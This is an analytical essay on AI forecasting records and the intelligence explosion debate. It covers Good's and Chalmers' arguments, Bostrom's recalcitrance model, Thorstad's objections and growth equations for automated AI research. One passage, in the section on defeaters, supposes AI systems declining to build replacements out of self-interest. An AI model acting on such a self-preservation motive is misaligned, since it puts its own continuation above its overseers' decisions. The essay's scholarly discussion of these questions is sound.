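Ramez Naam, who doubted a decade ago that AI was heading towards general intelligence, now argues that the famous charts badly mislead people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts scores from Epoch AI's index to estimate that the best models in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google imply horizons of only about 12 minutes and nine minutes, respectively. The gap is so large partly because 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation,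 not a METR measurement, and critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so some gap surely exists.

### Capability and its effects

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed. AI now matches radiologists on many specific image-reading tests, so his prediction of what it would do was fairly good, but he was bad at predicting what would happen to the profession. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Besides reading images, radiologists talk to doctors and patients, decide which scans to do and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton later said he had been talking only about reading images.

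Driverless cars are an exception to the apparent pattern of forecasters underestimating capability and overestimating social change. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. He had overestimated the technology. The cars couldn't drive safely enough without a person watching, which was a bigger obstacle than regulators or nervous passengers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did develop driverless cars, and by spring 2025 they were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

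The rule fails in the other direction too. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now thinks the number is in the billions. He calls it a myth that people with short timelines overestimate how fast AI will spread. He was wrong about chip factories, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology, which suggests that forecasters do overestimate how quickly people can build physical things. An app that anyone can open on a phone can spread much faster.

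Even on pure capability, enthusiasts sometimes expect progress too soon. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable indicators was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Epoch AI found that many forecasters expected the best models to score about 90% on a well-known coding test by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 80%. In 2026, however, AI advanced faster than people expected, as it usually has. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions for the year, and the prediction that AI would fail to play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old was already wrong by June.

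Leaders of AI companies tend to be right about the direction of progress but wrong about its timing. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By September 2026 AI was writing most of the code inside the companies that build it, but far from all the world's code. His forecast about entry-level office jobs runs until 2030. Revenue can also lag behind AI's abilities. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard named after the 2024 essay it grades, finds that AI met former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's benchmark forecasts, but revenue by spring 2026 was well below the $100 billion a year he had sketched.

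A better rule may be that AI does impressive things sooner than forecasters expect when answers are easy to check, but takes longer than they expect to become reliable enough to work without a person. An Olympiad problem needs one correct solution, whereas a driverless car has to avoid a serious mistake for millions of miles.

### What this means for superintelligence

Seventy years of failed predictions justify much less dismissal than people often suppose. Someone who knows only that researchers have tried and failed to build human-level AI every year for 70 years can estimate the chance of success with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened. After n years of failure, the rule puts the chance of success within the next m years at m/(n + m + 1). For the next ten years that is 10/81, or about 12%. This estimate is crude and ignores every measurement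 of progress, but it is well above zero.

Inventions that eventually work can also fail repeatedly first. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. But engineers have been promising cheap fusion power since the 1950s, and nobody has it yet. We can't distinguish these cases from a list of missed dates alone. Such a list is good reason to distrust anyone who confidently names a year for superintelligence, but it gives us little reason to think superintelligence is centuries away.

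The recent surprises show that AI has improved faster than many careful people expected at work humans already do, but they don't establish that superintelligence is close. METR's scale measures tasks by how long people need to finish them, so it can't measure a task that no person can finish. Extending the trend to superintelligence means assuming that progress will continue after human examples run out, and that skill at problems with checkable answers will carry over to judgement.

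A good record on near-term questions also doesn't show whom to believe about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions with known answers and their views on risks to humanity by 2100. One of the tournament's next AI questions, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

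## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the philosophical objections

People who expect machines to far exceed human ability usually rely on an argument as well as trends, and most versions of that argument go back to Good.

### Good's premises and the gap in them

Good's reasoning has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
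3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. If humans designed the first such machine, it could therefore design one better than itself, which could design a better one still.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

The first three steps are hard to fault, given how Good defines the machine. The fourth is also reasonable, and Chalmers (2010) spells it out more fully in *The Singularity* than Good did. The gap in the argument is between the last two steps. Being able to design a better machine doesn't mean that each improvement will be as large as the one before, or arrive as quickly. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, but none exceeds the starting point by more than about 21%.

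Good (1959) gave an earlier version of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a machine could design a better machine. His famous passage six years later changed "clearly" to "unquestionably" but still gave no reason to expect large or quick improvements.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley noticed that Good's argument seems to apply to teaching too, and Chalmers turned the remark into a parody in *The Singularity: A Reply*. In the parody, training teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and human brains can only learn so much. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI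 is different.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues for superintelligence from three premises: people will build human-level AI before long, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. He supports the first partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. For the second, he argues that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend. Having children is a way of making human-level intelligence that nobody knows how to extend, but programmers can improve almost any program.

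He tries to fill Good's gap with the third premise. His proportionality thesis holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can then design a successor that is at least 10% more intelligent than itself, so the gains don't shrink. After 49 such generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first.

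The thesis includes no estimate of how long a generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month and half a century at one a year. Chalmers expects them to be quick because the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains, but his conclusion would hold even if they were slow. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A person could accept his argument and still reject an intelligence explosion that fits years of progress into months.

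His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing can't establish a lasting trend, especially since no one had yet made the easiest discoveries. He also replies that critics don't deny that the thesis may have held at some point, only that it will keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement.

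The other objection is that intelligence isn't the same as design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Restricting the thesis to design ability doesn't help, because Turing's machines couldn't design anything.

Both replies succeed against the Turing example but leave the thesis open. Chalmers later called it the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of his 26 commentators had concentrated on it. The thesis is easier to test now than it was in 2010. Current AI models write code and help run experiments, so researchers can compare how much each one contributes to building the next.

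### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom put similar reasoning into a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first, people supply most of the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, and every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain.

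Suppose an AI past the crossover has an intelligence of 100 points, and each year it puts in as many units of effort as it has points of intelligence. If gaining one point takes 10 units of effort, the AI gains 10 points in the first year. Later gains depend on recalcitrance. The table shows the gains, calculated once a year, under four assumptions.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
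|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 110 | 180 | 613 |
| Stays the same | 110 | 161 | 259 |
| Rises in proportion | 110 | 150 | 200 |
| Rises with its square | 110 | 143 | 175 |

The AI improves every year in all four rows, so Good's first four steps fit any of them. If the AI improved continuously instead of once a year, the top row would reach infinity after exactly ten years. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, but growth is only linear when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) accuses Bostrom of ignoring this last possibility. That is a little unfair, because Bostrom says that people often make the easiest improvements first, though he doubts that this will matter much around the human level.

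Bostrom gives several reasons for this. An AI that had just learned to read as well as a person might get through the Library of Congress in weeks. Its owners could buy more computers and run more copies. Or a single missing insight might have been holding everything back. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but thinks they would bring limited gains, not a sustained explosion. He points out that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress and isn't superintelligent. He thinks the missing insight is possible too, but says Bostrom gives no evidence for it.

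Events since 2014 have weakened the case further. Companies had trained language models on much of the internet, and were spending billions of dollars on chips for them, well before the models could do much of a researcher's job. These sources of easy improvement were partly used up on the way to human-level AI, but Bostrom's argument depends on their still being available once AI reaches that level.

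Bostrom illustrates the top row with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that computing has improved at about this rate with roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad objects that each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971. The history of chips therefore suggests that recalcitrance was rising. Bostrom said that his scenario was only an illustration, but without it he has little evidence for the fastest kind of growth.

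### Four obstacles to rapid growth

Thorstad also makes a more general case against sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence, based on four obstacles and a point about the burden of proof.

The first obstacle is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of American drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He says giving the work to AI wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problem, not the researcher.

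Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but progress can still accelerate if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, makes this reply and compares it to models of economic growth. Drug research is also a poor analogy in one respect, because a better AI can work on the next AI, while a new drug doesn't help discover the next drug.

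Another objection is Thorstad's argument that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. If a process has ten equally long parts and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. But a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which most people would call an explosion. His arithmetic supports only the weaker conclusion that a bottleneck sets a maximum speed. How high that is depends on which parts of AI research resist automation.

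Physics also sets limits, as Littman argued. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Benthall argues that an AI can improve only so much by rewriting itself. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. After that it needs better data, which it has to collect from the world.

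But a limit far above the human level leaves room for a large rise in intelligence. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run through billions of cycles a second. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. Even if it had, machines could still outperform us by being faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that could do in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us even if none of its individual ideas were cleverer than theirs.

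*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) offers the board game Go as evidence that machines don't stop at the human level. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the best. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI can practise against itself millions of times without new outside data. AI research differs because many ideas have to be tested in slow, expensive experiments. Benthall's point about data is therefore stronger than his points about accuracy and speed, where he doesn't show that AI is near the limit.

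The last obstacle is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, though hardly anyone would say that computers became that much more intelligent. If each step up in intelligence takes a doubling of computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow absurdly fast.

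One answer is that software has improved as well as hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 a chess program on a mobile phone won a strong tournament while examining fewer than 20,000 a second. An AI that discovers better methods can improve without waiting for faster chips, and most accounts of an intelligence explosion rely on this.

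Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. In chess and Go, every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Chalmers concedes that his own argument depends on the scale too, since it could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure.

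Thorstad invites believers to name a plausible measure that has consistently grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published a year after his paper, is a good candidate. Computing power also grew exponentially over the same years, so the trend doesn't show how much AI could improve itself with a fixed supply of chips. Still, it shows that gains needn't look linear on a scale people care about.

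### Starting from a low probability

Thorstad's remaining objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Nothing has ever become thousands of times more intelligent by redesigning itself, so Thorstad thinks people should start with a low probability and raise it only if believers provide many excellent reasons. Williams accepts the same principle, writing that "crazy things rarely happen."

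Strong evidence can raise a low starting probability substantially. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance. An observation that is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't raises this to about 9%, and a second, independent observation of the same strength raises it to about 50%. Observations that strong are hard to find. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is astonishing, but it also fits a future in which AI becomes brilliant at mathematics and never improves itself very quickly, so it should raise the estimate by much less than a factor of ten.

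Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is more relevant. Williams cites a November 2026 METR assessment, which found that Anthropic's models had improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up. Thorstad's 2024 paper predates this kind of evidence.

Some people also dispute the starting point. The commenter on *Summary* cites work by the economist David Roodman suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, and doesn't find it extraordinary to expect that pattern to continue. But world population also grew hyperbolically and then stopped doing so, and world economic growth hasn't sped up since the 1960s. The long-run pattern is a reason not to start extremely low, but not much more than that.

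How extraordinary the claim is also depends on how long the growth has to last. Another commenter on *Summary* asks why it would need to last more than a few days. The reply is that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. The commenter answers that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world, whatever happens afterwards.

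The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it partly concern different claims. One is that AI will overtake people, and the other, which requires much more growth, is that AI will leave them as far behind as people have left mice. Thorstad's obstacles build up over many rounds of improvement, so they count more heavily against the second claim.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

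Calling a machine 10% or 100 times "more intelligent" assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. In the same year, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a brilliant mind can't make itself ever more brilliant in isolation. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* also criticizes Bostrom for saying too little about what intelligence is.

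This is a good objection to putting a mouse, a village idiot and Einstein on one line and extending it upwards. But Good's argument can be made without that line. Chalmers restates it using any ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. Programming is a plausible example, and skill at AI research is a better one. If each system can produce a successor that is proportionately better at AI research, that skill will explode whether or not it counts as intelligence.

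The restated argument proves less, though. Other abilities will rise only if they are correlated with the one that is exploding, or if AI that excels at research can build other systems that have them. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. He leaves open how closely abilities are linked, and says that links found in humans may not hold in machines. Kelly's objection is therefore most useful as a warning that AI could become superhuman at improving AI but stay mediocre at other things.

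### What could prevent an explosion anyway

Chalmers qualifies all his premises with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People might lose interest in building more intelligent AI or prevent others from building it, and the AI systems might realise that creating their own replacements was not in their interest.

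Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely defeater. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent such AI, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The campaign to ban superintelligence aims to create a defeater of this kind. If it succeeded, it would prevent an intelligence explosion without showing that Good's reasoning was wrong.

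### Scepticism about speed and scale

Thorstad says it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. His arguments support his more modest conclusion that nobody has yet given good enough reasons to be confident in the hypothesis. A gap in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, and each of his obstacles could slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

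The position Williams calls responsible scepticism fits the arguments better. A responsible sceptic expects self-improvement to be slower than believers think, superintelligence to be less powerful and more uneven, and the world to change more gradually. Such a sceptic doesn't claim that AI progress is about to stall, or that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never copy. Williams adds that the believers could still be right, and that society should give that possibility heavy weight in its decisions.

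One weakness of the position is that "slower" and "less powerful" are vague enough to fit almost any outcome. A sceptic who says only that believers exaggerate can hardly be proved wrong. If the sceptic instead predicted that AI would make AI research three times faster, and a believer predicted 100 times, events could show which of them was closer.

Researchers can't work out such numbers by reasoning alone. They have to find out how much more effort each further improvement takes, and whether better AI can provide that effort fast enough. They also need to know how much of the work has to wait for experiments, chips or people, how long one generation of AI takes to help produce the next, and whether AI that becomes much better at AI research also becomes much better at anything else.

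## The feedback loop in equations

In 1995, Charles Jones introduced what is now economists' standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. He used it to describe whole economies, and researchers now apply it to AI. One number in the equation measures how much extra researchers help, and another measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. Comparing the two shows whether progress would accelerate.

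### Software quality and research labour

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality. Researchers usually measure it by efficiency, so if this year's models need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The supply of chips stays fixed, because the question is whether software progress could speed up by itself.

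The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

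(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, a team that improves its software by 10% a month will manage only 5% a month once the software is twice as good. A company with human researchers can keep up its growth rate only by hiring more of them.

Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies more researchers. Suppose first that all software progress makes AI cheaper to run. When a model needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so doubling A doubles E. Now suppose that all progress makes training more efficient instead. The company then gets better automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth a proportional increase in their number, an assumption they call potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA,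 where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

(dA/dt)/A = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

Doubling software quality now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. In the long run, each doubling of research effort doubles software quality r times.

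For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole, which makes r about 0.31. If research effort grew at 4% a year, productivity would grow at about 1.25% a year. With returns that low, a self-improving AI workforce's progress would soon slow, so a software-driven explosion is possible only if returns to research are much higher for AI software than for technology in general. The explosion also depends on whether labour can replace compute in experiments, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows.

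### How many researchers AI could supply

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce from the amount of text AI can produce. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is roughly a researcher's working day. This gives

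10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. If people think at 380 words a minute, they think about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

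These worker counts apply only to tasks that AI can do, and today's AI can't do everything a top researcher does. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI capable of all that work would cost about as much to run as current models. If it cost 100 times as much, the number of workers would fall from 20 million to 200,000. To reach either number, the company would also have to use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

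The workforce could grow quickly, though. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many automated researchers in eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Better chips account for part of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce the same growth.

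The size of the workforce affects how fast progress is at the start, and r determines whether it then speeds up. Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, so r is below 1, and that a company replaces its human researchers with a workforce a thousand times larger. According to the equation, progress immediately becomes about 126 times faster and then starts to slow, but it doesn't return to its original speed until software has improved ten-million-fold. A low r therefore still allows an enormous burst of progress, though not sustained acceleration.

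Those particular numbers are unreliable because the equation puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

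### An explosion and a fizzle

Chan and colleagues avoid this problem in their own example by starting from today's pace of progress. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, so r is about 1.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1.40−1.01), or 1.31. The next doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before (1/1.31).

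The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time in which software progress alone has recently been doubling the efficiency of training. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. For growth to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Rounding up to nine doublings gives a total of

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

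If λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81. Every doubling therefore takes about 23% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about nine years. The table also includes the borderline case, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time.

| Case | 1st doubling | 3rd | 6th | 9th | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
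| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r = 1.39) | 4.5 months | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | about 17 months |
| λ = β (r = 1) | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 3.4 years |
| λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 (r = 0.7) | 4.5 months | 6.8 | 12.7 | 23.8 | about 9 years |

Software becomes 512 times better in all three cases. That is a lot of progress for nine years even in the failing case, although by the end software is improving at less than a sixth of its original rate.

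The two cases could be hard to tell apart early on. After one year, software would be about 13 times better in the accelerating case and about five times better in the failing one. Estimates of how fast AI software is improving already differ by about that much, from threefold to tenfold a year.

### Estimates of r

The values in the accelerating case come from Ho and Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models.

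These estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade. The estimates are uncertain partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software quality in each field and had to assume steady progress. They suspect that AI models trained to reason step by step have since sped up progress.

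Papers are also a poor measure of research effort. Language models use a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Software efficiency was growing about threefold a year, OpenAI's compute 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. Converting these to continuous growth rates and giving compute two-thirds of the weight, because it takes about two-thirds of research spending, gives

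r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

In a similar calculation in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software quality and research inputs were both tripling every year, which makes r exactly 1. The more direct measure of research effort gives a lower r than paper counts do, very close to the border between acceleration and slowdown.

But this method also leaves out university research, which AI companies borrow ideas from. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the estimated growth rate of research inputs and raise the estimate of r.

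Chan and colleagues give several other reasons why the estimates could be wrong. The most important reason to think they are too high is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may therefore have required more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if experiments need compute as well as labour, the effective r could be only a third as large, which would put it below 1 in all three fields.

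On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and better tools for it to use. Capability could also matter more than the equations imply, since many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. It is unclear which kind of efficiency to measure. The size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how efficiently AI runs, but the existing estimates of r use how efficiently companies can train it.

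Whatever r is today, it can't stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually approach the limits of what computers can do. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### The trouble with λ above 1

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They say they have too little data to estimate λ and β well separately, but hope their ratio is more reliable.

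If λ is 1, which economists find more plausible, and β stays at 1.01, r is 0.99, just under the threshold. With this small change, each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, so there is no explosion. Nine doublings take about three and a half years instead of 17 months.

This sensitivity check doesn't show that r is really 0.99. Because the same data produced both numbers, anyone who assumed a lower λ from the start would probably have estimated a lower β too. If the ratio stayed at 1.39, a λ of 1 would imply a β of about 0.72. Progress would still accelerate, with each doubling taking 82% as long as the last, and would become ten times faster after about 23 months. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, although their ratio determines whether it happens at all.

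### Better researchers and more researchers

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks.

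Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its own tasks faster and faster, then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improved, a fixed supply of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

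Tadepalli keeps λ at or below 1 and estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, using METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95% intervals are again wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw values from these ranges. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fastest fifth explode. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the 49% is not a full forecast.

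Cunningham and colleagues also give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that applies before full automation. They multiply r by two other numbers, which measure how strongly more capable AI raises research effort and how strongly better software raises AI's capability. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1. In Chan and colleagues' model of full automation, these two numbers multiply to exactly 1, so the condition is that r is above 1.

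For today's AI, Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 and the effect of software on capability, measured on an Epoch AI index, at 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if each point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. Even if they were right, productivity would have risen by only about 9% per point, and the product would be about 0.6.

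The gain per point is probably rising, since recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. In a note for METR, two members of the team call their calibration a very loose first draft. They say the most uncertain part is how AI's capability affects the speed of research, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Generation time

In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. If the pattern continued, software quality would reach infinity in month 19, less than two months later. Ord investigated which assumptions lead to this infinity and found it much harder to reach than the standard model suggests.

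The standard equation under full automation raises A to the power 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls this exponent r, and it is above 1 whenever λ/β is.) If the exponent is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. But other equations produce Ord's neglected class of curves, which outgrow every exponential without becoming infinite. One of them is

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Growth could follow this equation if automated researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Ord tests whether an equation reaches infinity in finite time by adding up the time A needs for every small gain. A finite total means the curve has a singularity, but for this equation the total is infinite, so it has none. Ord considers such cases a narrow exception as long as the feedback is continuous, since slightly more duplication of work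 could turn them into ordinary slower growth.

Real feedback happens in steps, not continuously. When a microphone picks up sound from a speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI research, a step can last months. Ord calls the length of one full turn of the loop its generation time. If each generation takes three months and makes a finite improvement, there are only four improvements a year, so AI can't become infinitely good by any given date, however large the improvements are.

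Reaching infinity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total stays finite. Halving it each time is enough, but shrinking it from a year to half a year, a third, a quarter and so on is not, because those times add up without limit. The size of each improvement matters much less. Ord proves that if generation time shrinks fast enough, a singularity requires only that the gains add up without limit, so even a gain of one unit per generation is enough.

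The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and runs on the computers it improves. Each doubling of computer speed then halves the time AI needs for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. In reality, factories and experiments would stop the doubling time from shrinking long before that.

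Doubling time can't replace generation time in this argument. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If a new generation of AI still took three months when software quality was doubling every 16 days, each generation would be about 55 times better than the last. Doubling time can therefore fall towards zero while generation time stays the same, which makes growth faster than exponential but doesn't produce a singularity. Ord thinks this is the default outcome when feedback comes in steps.

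Different parts of AI development also have different generation times. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of the system. He thinks it very unlikely that overall generation time can get close to zero.

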